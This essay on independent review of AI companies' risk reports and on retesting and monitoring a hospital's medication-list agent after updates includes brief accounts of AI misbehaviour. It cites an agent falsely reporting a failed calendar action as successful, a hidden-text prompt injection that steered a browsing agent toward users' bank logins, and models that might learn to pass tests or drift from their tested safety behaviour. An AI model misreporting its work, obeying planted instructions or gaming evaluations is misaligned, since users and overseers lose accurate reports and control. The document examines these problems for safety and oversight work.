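AI developers have recently begun to let outsiders examine their claims about risk. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors. It therefore shows the evidence to outside evaluators, who publish their conclusions. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic requires evaluators to have expertise, independence, access and freedom to publish.

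Independence means that the assessor doesn't gain if the agent passes. A pharmacist who held shares in the supplier might mark a doubtful list as correct without intending to cheat. Access matters because an assessor who sees only a summary can't tell what its author left out. The right to publish protects readers from selective reporting. If a hospital could suppress bad reviews, the public would see only good ones, even if every assessor were honest.

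### Outside checks at AI companies

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports several times. In May, METR (2026) concluded that the February report did not adequately support its claim that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models automating research. METR published both its original review and an updated one, with an appendix on the differences.

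The October review by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, had narrower access. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the August report and described their work as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review, but did neither. The reviewers made only minor changes after Anthropic commented, and none altered their conclusions.

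Jurkovic and colleagues thought Anthropic was probably right to call the risk low, but mainly because its models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They thought the evidence fell far short of ruling out misalignment, and they weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Examples missing from the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers of the public version alone could not have discovered this, which is a strong argument for giving reviewers access to unpublished material. The veto remains a weakness even though Anthropic did not use it, because reviewers who know about a veto may soften their criticism in advance.

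METR had much better access for its next review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which was published on 5 November and drew on extensive non-public data. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic could still redact non-public information, but METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended on the redacted material.

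On the same day, METR published a report on the pace of AI development at Anthropic. Four researchers had spent 11 weeks at the company to prepare it. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others develop AI faster. The extra access probably made METR's judgement better informed, but outsiders had to take more of it on trust.

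Cotra (2026), who works at METR but writes in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that such trust is a poor basis for safety standards. She considers talk of "auditing" AI companies premature because they rarely make structured claims that anyone could prove false, and because there is no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Good results on alignment tests may show only that training taught the model to do well on them. Anthropic's concern about secrets is reasonable, but an expert's private opinion gives other researchers little to test or improve.

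An assessor can at least make clear how much is missing. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, opens with a statement that, except where noted, no further redacted information was important to its conclusions. This lets readers judge how far to trust a conclusion when they can't see all the evidence for it.

The arrangement Anthropic announced on 15 October removes the veto for some evaluators. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that the arrangement followed concerns that AI companies had too much influence over reviews of their work. Six METR employees received office space, company hardware and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can still require redactions in a few categories, such as customer data, legally privileged information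 and details of model architecture. Clubic notes that if METR thinks Anthropic has redacted too much, it can object publicly without revealing the contents.

METR is the only evaluator with this much access. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes two lower tiers. Evaluators in the middle tier see less than METR but can also publish without approval, while those in the lowest tier do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. "Independently evaluated" could refer to very different amounts of access and freedom, so a readiness report should state how much of each the assessor had.

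OpenAI has promised to bring in outside evaluators in a similar way, according to UA.News. Anthropic compares its own evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. Mother Jones considers them far less independent than bank examiners, partly because their access still depends on each company's policy. METR takes no money from AI companies, and none of its employees held shares in Anthropic at the time of the November report. But it disclosed that one co-author had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during the project, and it has acknowledged that some of its staff have close social ties to people at AI companies. It has since changed its rules to require anyone who receives a similar job offer to withdraw from the project. Disclosure lets readers take a conflict of interest into account, though it doesn't remove the conflict.

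### An outside check for the hospital

These assessors examine the dangers of a company's models in general, so a favourable review from METR would not show that an agent can prepare this hospital's medication lists. The hospital needs its own outside assessor, such as a team of pharmacists from another hospital that has no contract with the supplier.

Their job would be easier than METR's in one respect, because the hospital's main claims are counts that someone else can repeat. Little of the evidence needs to stay secret. The hospital has to protect patients' records, but it can publish the marking rules, the counts and a description of every kind of error.

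The assessors should mark the lists again, starting with the 582 that the hospital counted as correct. Checking a small sample would expose careless marking. If one in 20 of those lists were actually wrong, a random sample of 59 would have at least a 95% chance of including one. But the hospital passed its own test so narrowly that finding four wrong lists among the 582 would turn the pass into a fail, and a sample of 59 would have only about a 35% chance of including any of those four. Raising that chance to 95% would mean checking about 306 lists. Checking all 582 would take about 97 hours, which is reasonable when the result decides whether the agent goes into use.

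They should also seed their own errors, in case the pharmacists have learned to recognise the hospital's, and they should read the agent's logs for steps that the first testers missed. The hospital should agree in writing, before the work begins, that they may publish whatever they find. It can ask them to remove anything that identifies a patient, and it can publish a reply, but it should not be able to stop or delay publication, because patients will be using the lists in the meantime.

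## Revising the report when the model or its surroundings change

The invented hospital's rating expires in June 2027, or earlier if the configuration, task or oversight policy changes, as at least one probably will. After a change, the hospital needs requalification, the renewed testing required before a rating applies to a changed configuration, team or task. Repeating every test after every change would be safest but would take up pharmacists' time, so the hospital has to work out which results each change has made obsolete.

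### What each change requires

Chatrath and colleagues give three rules, which depend on whether the change could have altered the agent's work. If the hospital changes only an assumption, such as the required reliability or the price of a review, it can recompute the rating from existing results. If it changes the marking, it can re-score the saved runs, as long as the records contain everything the new marking rule needs. If the agent, its tools, its environment or the population of cases changes, the agent has to do the work again.

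Recomputing the rating takes minutes. If the hospital raised its requirement for correct lists from 95% to 96%, the lower bound of 95.6% would fall short and the rating would lapse without any new test.

If an answer key needs correcting but the test cases are sound, evaluators can re-mark the saved replies without running the model again. The maintainers of *AusClinBench* (2026), a test of models on Australian clinical policy, did this in October 2026 after correcting an answer key on acute rheumatic fever to match the current guideline. If the test cases are flawed, the model has to be run again on corrected ones. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) reports that when the maintainers of a programming benchmark revised some of its tasks and reran the agents, the pass rate on one task rose from 5% to 80%. On another it fell from 53.3% to 36.7%, because the old version had accepted wrong answers.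 Anyone who compared the old and new scores would have mistaken a change in the test for a change in the agents.

For the hospital, the rules work out as follows:

| What changes | What the hospital does |
|---|---|
| Required reliability, cost of a review | Recomputes the rating from saved results |
| Marking rule or answer key | Re-scores saved runs, and reruns any case whose record lacks something the new rule needs |
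| Model, instructions, settings or agent software | Reruns the agent, then repeats the joint test with pharmacists |
| Tools or permissions | Does the same, and tests what the agent does with the new access or without the old |
| Patients, such as those of a new ward | Runs the agent on held-out cases from the new group |
| Pharmacists | Repeats the seeded-error test, then recomputes |
| Review threshold | Chooses it on development cases, then tests it on new held-out cases |

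The row on pharmacists is stricter than READY. Chatrath and colleagues treat the reviewers' accuracy as an assumption, so new reviewers require only a new calculation. The hospital measured its pharmacists' accuracy and should measure that of their replacements too. It can reuse the agent's saved runs, because pharmacists see a list only after the agent has finished it.

Changes to tools are easy to underestimate. In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) gave six models simple jobs in a calendar, a task list and a mail program, then changed one detail of the tool without notice. In one case, they renamed the calendar's participant field from "attendees" to "guests". The calendar still accepted the old name but ignored it, so the agent created a meeting with no participants and told the user it had succeeded.

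The damage was worst when the meaning of a number changed and the documentation did not explain the change. Agents with no memory of the tool succeeded 63% of the time, compared with 23% for agents that remembered the old version. The researchers built these tools to fail silently, whereas many real tools would return an error. Still, if the hospital's agent keeps notes from earlier lists, a test that starts with an empty memory could miss this failure. The hospital should test the agent with the memory it will have in use, or clear the memory whenever a tool changes.

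### Pinned versions and unannounced updates

These rules help only if the hospital knows that something has changed. The hospital can pin the model, which means telling the provider's service to use one fixed version rather than the newest. Otherwise, the provider can change the hospital's configuration at any time. For example, *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) reports that DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases in nineteen months.

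A study of nine companies that sell access to their own models found that five documented a model version that customers could pin. None gave outsiders a way to verify that the model answering a request was the one described in the company's safety tests. The study used only public information, so a large customer may be able to get more by contract, and a hospital should ask.

An unannounced change to a model can be large. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, tested how a version of ChatGPT-5 responded to users with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. They used a "latest" name, which OpenAI can point at a new model whenever it chooses. When they tested the same name again two months later, the balance of harmful and helpful behaviour had reversed.

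Pinning a model to a dated version may not fully prevent changes in its behaviour. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports an experiment on a dated version of GPT-4o. An effect that was strong in May 2026 had disappeared in all eight repeats by June. The researchers infer an unannounced update, but they could not inspect OpenAI's service, and this is a single case.

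The software around the model also changes. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) examined 1,886 releases of five coding agents and found that their developers revised the instructions sent to the model, often without documenting why. A hospital that pinned the model but let the agent's software update automatically would end up with an untested configuration, so it should turn off automatic updates. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026), written for industrial plants, recommends recording the model's identifier with every decision. If the hospital also recorded the software release, it could later find every list that a faulty version had produced.

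### When the old version disappears

Once a provider retires a pinned version, every request to it fails. Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, reports that Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models. OpenAI promises at least six months for most models but may give as little as two weeks for previews. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026) describes a company with more than a dozen products built on language models, which has had to replace models about once a year.

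Many developers update their programs too late. Kim studied changes to open-source programs that used retired models, and estimates that developers made 82% of these changes after the model's shutdown date. The median change came 39 days after shutdown. Some programs hid the failure, including one for identifying dog breeds from pictures that answered "Golden Retriever" every time. Only 4.5% of the developers' notes on these changes mentioned a test suite.

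Many of these programs were probably hobby projects, and a hospital should be better organised. But Kim's comparison of notice periods is relevant to any customer. When OpenAI gave a year's notice before retiring one service, developers made about 13% of the changes late, compared with 89% for Anthropic's models, which had 60 to 114 days' notice. Moving off the service took more rewriting than replacing a model does, which may also have encouraged developers to plan. The hospital should ask for a long notice period in its contract and start testing a replacement as soon as the provider announces a retirement date.

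### What updates do to agents

In the best-known study of this problem, now mainly of historical interest, Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and found large changes on several tasks. tairc's *Version Drift* points out that outsiders could observe the changes but could not tell what had caused them.

Recent updates have often been improvements. *SWE Atlas* (2026) tested the Claude Opus models released between August 2025 and April 2026 on three kinds of programming work, with 30 tasks of each kind. Every release did better than the one before.

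But the same update can help one agent and harm another. In *BC-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, replacing Claude Opus 4.5 with Opus 4.6 raised the share of bugs fixed by 5.3 percentage points. In *AgentSPEX* (2026), the same replacement lowered the scores of two other coding agents on a different benchmark by 1.2 and 6.8 points. *AgentSPEX* suggests that an agent is more sensitive to a new model when its developers mix its instructions with its program code. The paper promotes a rival design, so this explanation needs independent support. Even so, instructions written for one model may well suit its successor badly, and the hospital may have to rewrite them, using only development cases.

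Updates to the surrounding software can matter as much. In *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026), Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues kept one model fixed and tested 35 successive releases of the coding agent Qwen Code, running each release twice on the same 50 tasks. Success rates ranged from 23% to 39% with no significant trend, and one of the earliest releases was among the best.

Part of that range is luck. The two runs of a task gave different results 12.3% of the time. By a rough calculation, that much variation would spread the scores of 35 identical releases over about 10 points. The remaining differences are still a concern, because every example of declining quality that the researchers traced had passed all the project's automatic checks. Those checks tested whether the software worked but did not measure how well the agent did its job.

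### Testing both versions on the same cases

An average can improve while many individual results get worse. Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, studied three upgrades between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They gave each model 900 questions 50 times to separate real changes from chance. Upgrades that raised the average score by up to 7.3 points also made answers reliably worse on as many as 8.3% of the questions. That study used exam-style questions and instructions, but the same pattern can occur in agents. In *AdvSim2Real* (2026), the last update to a web-browsing agent turned 48 failures into successes and 33 successes into failures, a net gain of 15 over 450 attempts.

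Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, use "negative flip" to mean a case that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. The negative flip rate is the number of negative flips divided by the number of cases the old version got right.

A paired test finds them by giving both versions the same cases. The hospital would run the new version on the saved records of its 600 test patients while the old version stayed in service. Pharmacists would then mark the new lists without knowing which version wrote them. In the continuing invented example, the results are:

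| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Old version right** | 509 | 22 |
| **Old version wrong** | 40 | 29 |

The update fixes 40 errors and adds 22, so the agent working alone gets 549 lists right (91.5%), up from 531 (88.5%). The negative flip rate is 22 ÷ 531, or 4.1%.

Pairing makes the comparison more precise because both versions are tested on the same easy and difficult patients. If the update made no real difference, a split as uneven as 40 to 22 would occur only about 3% of the time. If the hospital had tested the versions on two different groups of 600 patients, a gap of at least three points would occur by chance about 8% of the time.

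Some flips happen without any update, since an agent can give different answers to the same case. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) notes that in the 2023 study, the same version gave different answers on 2.8% or 7.0% of repeated questions. The hospital should therefore also run the old version twice. If its two runs differ on nearly 62 lists, most of the changes in the table could be noise.

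Retesting only the cases that the old version got wrong takes less work, but it misses any new errors in the other cases. *Multi-LLM Orchestration for High-Quality Code Generation* (2025) does this between yearly full tests, and reduced the amount of text its models had to generate by 83% on average. In the hospital, this retest would find all 40 repairs and none of the 22 new errors. The agent would appear to get 571 lists right, or 95.2%, and someone might conclude that it no longer needed pharmacists.

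The hospital also can't count on predicting which lists an update will break. Sheng and Lu tried to predict such failures from signals such as a model's confidence and the difference between the two versions' outputs. The best signal depended on the task, and none worked best for every update. They studied small models and could inspect their internal workings, which a customer of a commercial service usually can't do.

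### A better agent and a worse result

The new errors matter more than a count alone would show, because most of them are in lists that go out without review. Those 420 lists contain 15 of the 22 new errors but only 5 of the 40 repairs.

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong lists, agent alone | 69 | 51 |
| Wrong among the 420 unreviewed | 9 | 9 − 5 + 15 = 19 |
| Wrong among the 180 reviewed | 60 | 60 − 35 + 7 = 32 |
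| Missed by pharmacists (15%) | 9 | about 5 |
| Wrong when they reach the pharmacy | 18 | about 24 |
| Correct when they reach the pharmacy | 97.0% | 96.0% |
| Lower confidence bound | 95.6% | about 94.4% |

The update removes 28 errors from the reviewed lists, but only about four fewer patients receive a wrong list, because pharmacists were already catching most of those errors. It also adds ten errors to the unreviewed lists, all of which reach patients. The lower bound falls below 95%, so if the hospital installs the update, its rating lapses and the new test results don't justify renewing it. If the hospital can stay on the old version, the old rating still holds.

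The unreviewed lists now also fail when assessed separately. About 95.5% of them are correct, with a lower bound of about 93.4%. Chance is unlikely to explain the decline. If the update were equally likely to fix or break an unreviewed list, at least 15 of the 20 changes would be new errors only about 2% of the time.

For simplicity, the calculation assumes that the same 420 lists go out unreviewed and that pharmacists still catch 85% of the errors they see. In reality, a new version would also produce different confidence figures and send different lists to review. *RADE* (2026) suggests measuring the share of cases whose outcome type changes, for example from release to review. This measure helps find lists to inspect but, as *RADE* acknowledges, it misses changes in content when the outcome type stays the same. In the example it would be zero, although 62 lists changed from right to wrong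 or the reverse.

The 85% may also be too high. A third of the reviewed lists used to be wrong, and now fewer than a fifth are. People tend to miss a larger share of errors when errors become rarer, so the agent's improvement could make its reviewers less reliable.

The hospital could send more lists to review, but it would have to choose the new threshold on development cases and test it on fresh ones. It could get fresh cases by having the new version prepare lists for current patients without sending them, which *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) calls shadow deployment.

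If the provider were about to retire the old version, the hospital might not have time for this. Until the new tests were complete, it could prepare lists by hand again or have pharmacists review every list. If the pharmacists still caught 85% of the errors, about 8 of 600 lists would be wrong after review. The reviews would add 70 hours of work per 600 lists, and tired reviewers might catch fewer errors.

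### Evidence on rare failures

Updates are an even bigger problem for the limit on severe failures. The hospital can't drop its second check on high-risk drugs until 2,995 lists have passed without a severe failure. If it has time to mark 100 lists a week, which takes about 17 hours, the count would take 30 weeks. If a new version arrived every 13 weeks and the count restarted each time, the hospital would never mark more than 1,300 lists from any one version. Even if none of those lists had a severe failure, the hospital couldn't rule out a rate of 2.3 severe failures per 1,000, more than twice its limit.

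Thirteen weeks is slow for some software. The five coding agents that Ben Sghaier and colleagues studied averaged between 1.5 and 18 releases a week.

Adding the old version's lists to the new count would mean assuming that the update did not make severe failures more common, which is what the hospital needs to find out. If the hospital had 2,000 clean lists from the old version and 995 from the new one, the total would be 2,995, but the new version's lists alone would rule out only rates above about three per 1,000.

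The hospital can carry evidence over more soundly if it has kept each patient's records as they stood when the agent started work. It can then run the new version on the 2,000 old cases and have software compare the new lists with the old ones. Where both versions produced the same entries and explanations, the pharmacist's mark still applies, since the harm a list could do doesn't depend on which program wrote it. If a fifth of the lists differed, pharmacists would have to mark 400 instead of 2,000, saving about 267 hours.

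This works only if today's patients resemble the old ones and nobody has used the old cases to adjust the new version. The hospital must also check the logs, because the new version could write the same list but send it to the wrong pharmacy. The method also fails if the agent asks pharmacists questions as it works.

Evidence about the pharmacists is harder to apply to the new version. They caught 34 of 40 seeded errors, but most of the 40 were modelled on the old version's mistakes. If the old version usually wrote wrong doses and the new one leaves medicines out, that result is weak evidence of how many of the new errors they'll catch.

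### Agents that learn during use

All of this assumes that a model changes only when a new version is released. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) considers continual learning, in which a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, would change as people used it. A coding assistant might learn from users' objections that refusing is usually a mistake, and gradually start helping with things it should decline. Nobody would have decided to make this change, and there would be no new version number to alert people relying on the model's test results.

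The article suggests limiting how far a model may move from its tested state, logging what it learns, keeping its safety behaviour in a fixed part of the model, and certifying it continuously. It says none of these methods is fully developed. One drawback of frequent testing is that the model could learn from the tests how to pass them.

The article regards continual learning in the most advanced models as a fairly distant prospect, and distinguishes it from an agent's memory, which leaves the weights unchanged and which someone can delete. That distinction matters less for a readiness report, because in experiments by Xu and colleagues, memory alone turned a successful agent into one that usually failed. The hospital should therefore treat stored notes as part of the configuration. It can clear them after every list, or freeze them and approve additions in batches, testing each batch as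 it would any other update.

### Retraining the overseers

Pharmacists who are used to the old version's mistakes may look for the wrong ones in the new version's lists. Aviation has long dealt with a similar problem through differences training, which teaches pilots qualified on one version of an aircraft how another differs. US regulators set the level of training according to the size of the differences, from reading a description at the lowest level to practising in a full flight simulator or the aircraft itself at the highest.

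The Boeing 737 MAX shows what can go wrong. Its engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and mounted further forward, which changed how it handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. Boeing wanted airlines' existing 737 pilots to fly the new aircraft without simulator training, and it had promised one customer a discount of $1 million per aircraft if that training was required. Regulators accepted a short computer-based course, and neither the course nor the pilots' manual explained MCAS. During development, Boeing extended MCAS to operate at lower speeds. The officials who set the training requirements did not know this, and Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had deceived them.

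On two 737 MAX flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, a faulty reading from a single sensor caused MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. When US regulators allowed the 737 MAX to fly again in November 2020, they required both software changes and simulator training for pilots.

Better training might not have saved either flight, because the design let one bad sensor trigger the system, but the hospital can still learn from the case. The people who decide on retraining need a full account of the changes and should not be the ones who would have to pay for the retraining. They should judge a difference by what it could do in a rare emergency, even if the screen looks the same. A supplier that advertises an update as needing no retraining should have to show that reviewers catch the new version's errors as well as they caught the old one's.

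For a small change, the hospital could give pharmacists a page of examples. For a new model, pharmacists should work through lists that contain its new errors, rehearse taking over from it, and repeat the seeded-error test. Retraining pharmacists would not help with the 15 new errors they never see in the example, which only a change to the oversight policy or the agent could fix.

### What the law requires after an update

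The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, lets a manufacturer submit a predetermined change control plan along with its product. The plan describes each change the manufacturer intends to make, how the manufacturer will test it, what result it must achieve, and the risks involved. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. Changes outside the plan may need one.

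The hospital could write a similar plan, whether or not its agent counts as a medical device. It might allow a model update to go live only if the lower bounds for all lists and for the unreviewed lists both reach 95% on fresh cases, and the paired test shows no new severe failure. The update in the example would fall short of 95% on both bounds. As with the original requirements, the hospital should set these conditions before it sees any results.

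The EU AI Act defines a "substantial modification" as a change that the supplier did not plan for in its original assessment and that either affects the system's compliance with the Act or alters its intended purpose. A high-risk system needs a new assessment after such a change. If the system keeps learning in use, changes that the supplier set out in advance do not count, which is similar to the FDA's approach. An organisation that substantially modifies someone else's high-risk system takes on the supplier's legal duties, so a hospital should get advice before it rewrites an agent's instructions. The EU has postponed its main requirements for high-risk systems, so the hospital has time to prepare.

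The definition contains no numbers, so a supplier could argue that the example update complies because the agent became more accurate, while the hospital could reply that more patients would receive a wrong list. Abraham and Bucknall criticise terms like this one because laws rarely tie them to measurable changes in behaviour. They would require a full re-evaluation when a model's abilities or refusals change by more than a set amount, and updated documents when its answers to a fixed set of questions drift. Providers would also have to disclose any change to a component such as the instructions or a safety filter. Abraham and Bucknall admit that a provider could tune its model to keep its answers to the fixed questions stable while its other behaviour changed.

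The EU's voluntary Code of Practice asks developers of the most advanced models to give regulators a report on each model's most serious risks and to keep it up to date. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a sample company policy based on the Code. The company would repeat its full risk assessment whenever a model's abilities, tendencies, configuration or tools changed materially. It would also do so every six months for its most capable models unless, for example, nothing relevant had changed or a more capable model was less than a month away. It would run lighter tests at set points in between, such as before giving a model new tools.

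California's SB 53 requires developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations to publish a transparency report when they release a new model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The law does not define "substantially modified." The largest of these developers must also review their safety frameworks at least once a year and publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days.

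The Code and SB 53 are mainly about catastrophes, such as help with biological weapons. A developer could comply with both and still release an update that made medication lists worse. The FDA and the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems are more relevant to the hospital's problem, but the duty to retest falls mainly on the supplier, which can't know how well this hospital's pharmacists will catch the new errors.

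### Full or proportionate retesting

The strictest policy is to suspend an agent as soon as its model changes. *Recursive Governance* (2026) would do this whenever the provider releases a new model version, and would reinstate the agent only after it passes a new validation. Agents in the framework's Tier 1 and Tier 2 could not get a waiver. The policy is simple, hard to evade, and consistent with evidence that small updates can have large effects and that nobody can reliably predict which cases they will break.

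Suspending the agent could harm patients, because the hospital would have to prepare lists by hand, possibly with more errors than the agent makes. Strict rules could also delay updates that fix a security hole or a dangerous fault. If every change required months of work, staff would be tempted to describe changes as too minor to count, or to avoid updating until the old version was no longer available.

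*Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption* argues that how thoroughly an updated model is assessed should depend on what changed. It classifies 143 update notices that five AI developers published between October 2023 and January 2025, and finds that 61.1% of the updates could increase the risk of large-scale harm and 4.8% concentrated on safety. It would require a comprehensive assessment for updates that add abilities or features, and a simplified one or none for minor performance improvements. It compares this approach with the Code of Practice's treatment of "safely derived" models, which lets a developer reuse earlier work if a new model is no more capable than its parent and no less safe.

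This scheme is weak because someone has to classify an update before testing it, usually from the provider's description. The example update would look like a minor performance improvement. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) notes that providers publish release notes but rarely disclose what an update has made worse.

Proportionate retesting is still the better choice for the hospital, provided the hospital judges each change by what it could affect, not by how small the provider says it is. A spelling correction in the pharmacists' help page needs no test. Any change to the model, instructions, tools or agent software should go through the paired test, which takes mostly computer time because pharmacists mark only the lists that differ. If no lists differ, and the logs and confidence figures show no change in how the agent worked or which lists it would send to review, the hospital can record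 the change and extend the rating to the new configuration. Otherwise, the new version needs the full joint test on fresh cases before it replaces the old one.

An urgent security fix can't always wait for testing. The hospital could install it at once if pharmacists reviewed every list until the tests were done. If there weren't enough pharmacists to review them all, the hospital could switch the agent off.

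## Monitoring the rating in use and withdrawing it

The hospital's rating can become false before it expires, even if nobody changes the agent. The joint test measured 97.0% with particular patients and pharmacists under a particular workload, and all of these change.

### How a rating becomes false without an update

Suppose the agent gets 1% of short unreviewed lists wrong and 6% of long ones. If a fifth of the lists are long, 2% are wrong overall. If a hard winter brings in older patients and three-fifths of the lists are long, the overall error rate doubles to 4%, even though the error rate for each kind of list hasn't changed.

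Attackers also change their methods, but a test of resistance to attack stays the same. *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) describes instructions hidden in a web page that sent Perplexity's Comet agent to a user's banking site to extract login details. A letter scanned into a patient's record could also contain hidden text, and the hospital's report lists that as untested.

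The review can weaken as the number of patients grows. A pharmacist who has time to review 48 lists in a shift can cover 30% of 150 lists a day, which is 45, but not 30% of 170, which is 51. The pharmacists may also tire or get out of practice.

### What to monitor

Audits of unreviewed lists matter most, because nobody else looks at those lists before the patient does. The hospital already marks 100 random lists a week to count severe failures. If about 50 of them went out without review, the same marking gives a weekly error rate for unreviewed lists. The lists have to be chosen at random, because auditors who pick odd-looking ones will find more errors than the test did. When auditors find an error, they have to ring the patient's pharmacy at once.

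The hospital should also keep seeding errors all year, because a trial in December is weak evidence about the same pharmacists in May. If they still catch 85% of errors, the chance that they catch 28 or fewer out of 40 is only about 1%, so the hospital should respond to a result that low.

The override rate, the share of reviewed lists that pharmacists change, costs almost nothing to record but is easy to misread. In the joint test, pharmacists corrected 51 of 180 reviewed lists, or 28%. If the rate later fell to 14%, there would be at least two explanations:

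| | Better agent | Inattentive pharmacists |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong lists among 180 reviewed | 30 | 60 |
| Share that pharmacists catch | 85% | 42.5% |
| Lists changed | about 26 (14%) | about 26 (14%) |
| Wrong lists that get through | about 4 | about 34 |

Seeded errors can separate the two. Out of 40, the attentive pharmacists would catch about 34 and the inattentive ones about 17.

Near misses are errors that someone caught in time or that happened to do no harm, such as a wrong dose that the pharmacy queried. They are more common than injuries, so they give earlier warning. But the count depends on people reporting them, and busy staff may report fewer.

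### Setting triggers in advance

The hospital should set its triggers before the agent starts work, as it did its requirements, and write them into the report.

One simple method keeps a running score. Each week, auditors mark 50 unreviewed lists. The hospital adds the number of wrong lists to the score and subtracts 2, but never lets the score fall below zero:

new score = max(0, old score + wrong lists − 2)

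Statisticians call this a cumulative sum, or CUSUM. The joint test found about 2% of unreviewed lists wrong, which would mean an average of one wrong list a week. The hospital accepts at most 5%, which would mean an average of 2.5 a week. Subtracting 2 each week therefore keeps the score near zero while the agent performs as tested, but the score climbs if the error rate reaches the limit. For example, weekly counts of 1, 3, 2 and 4 give scores of 0, 1, 1 and 3.

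The hospital then has to choose the score at which it acts:

| Score that triggers action | Average time to a false alarm if 2% are wrong | Average time to an alarm if 5% are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 weeks | 2 weeks |
| 3 | 167 weeks | 5 weeks |
| 5 | about 2,300 weeks | 9 weeks |

Suppose each alarm requires pharmacists to mark 200 more lists, which takes about 33 hours. A trigger at 1 would cause about two false alarms every six months, compared with about one every three years for a trigger at 3. Waiting for 3 would delay the response to a real problem by about three weeks. If 200 lists a week go out unreviewed, about 17 more patients would get a wrong list in that time. The higher trigger still seems better, because staff who have answered several false alarms may not take the next one seriously. These figures assume that the true error rate began at 2%, but rates of up to 3.7%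 were also plausible given the test results. Alarms would be more frequent if the rate had been that high all along.

The hospital's full set of triggers, all invented, might look like this:

| Response | Trigger | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | The score reaches 3, or pharmacists catch 28 or fewer of the last 40 seeded errors | Auditors mark 200 more lists or retest the pharmacists, and look for the cause |
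| Narrower scope | The score reaches 5, or errors cluster in one group of patients | A pharmacist reviews every list from the affected group, or every list if no group stands out |
| Suspension | A severe failure reaches a pharmacy, the agent exceeds its permissions, or the stop control fails | The agent stops, and pharmacists prepare lists by hand |

The hospital suspends the agent after a single severe failure, because each one could injure somebody. It will therefore sometimes suspend an agent that meets the requirement. Even if the true rate were one severe failure per 2,000 lists, half the limit, there would be a 78% chance of at least one in 3,000 lists. Such suspensions are acceptable if they last a few days, while pharmacists find out what went wrong and whether it could happen again. If they can't find the cause, or nobody can fix it, the hospital should withdraw the rating.

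Stopping an agent should be easier than restarting it. Any pharmacist on duty may stop the hospital's agent, but the chief pharmacist and the medical director should both have to sign before it restarts.

### Widening authority in stages

California already permits driverless cars in stages. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues the permits, sets out its rules in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). A company must test its cars with a safety driver, then without one, before it can apply to offer a commercial service. It must complete 50,000 miles at each testing stage for ordinary cars, and prepare a safety case.

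Driving 50,000 miles can reveal that a car drives badly, but it is too short a test to show that the car is safer than human drivers. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, uses a human benchmark of 3.77 injury crashes per million miles. At that rate, an average human driver would have about an 83% chance of covering 50,000 miles without an injury crash. The later stages therefore depend on the safety case and on what happens after the permit is issued.

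The rules also let the DMV restrict a permit by limiting a company's fleet size, locations, speed or weather conditions. The DMV can also withdraw a permit entirely. The company Cruise lost both its commercial permit and its permit to test without a driver, according to a California State Assembly document.

The hospital could start by having the agent draft lists for pharmacists to approve. Auditors would count its errors before the pharmacists corrected them, so this stage would produce evidence for the next. The agent could then send lists by itself on two wards, for patients who aren't taking high-risk drugs, and later on the other wards. The hospital should expand the agent's role in only one way at a time, or it won't know which change caused a new problem. If a trigger fires, the agent should go back to the last stage at which its results were good.

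### Waymo's freeway rides

Waymo also expanded its service in stages. In November 2025, it began offering freeway rides in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix, at first only to selected riders, according to ABC7 Bay Area's *Waymo self-driving cars to hit Los Angeles, San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix* (2025).

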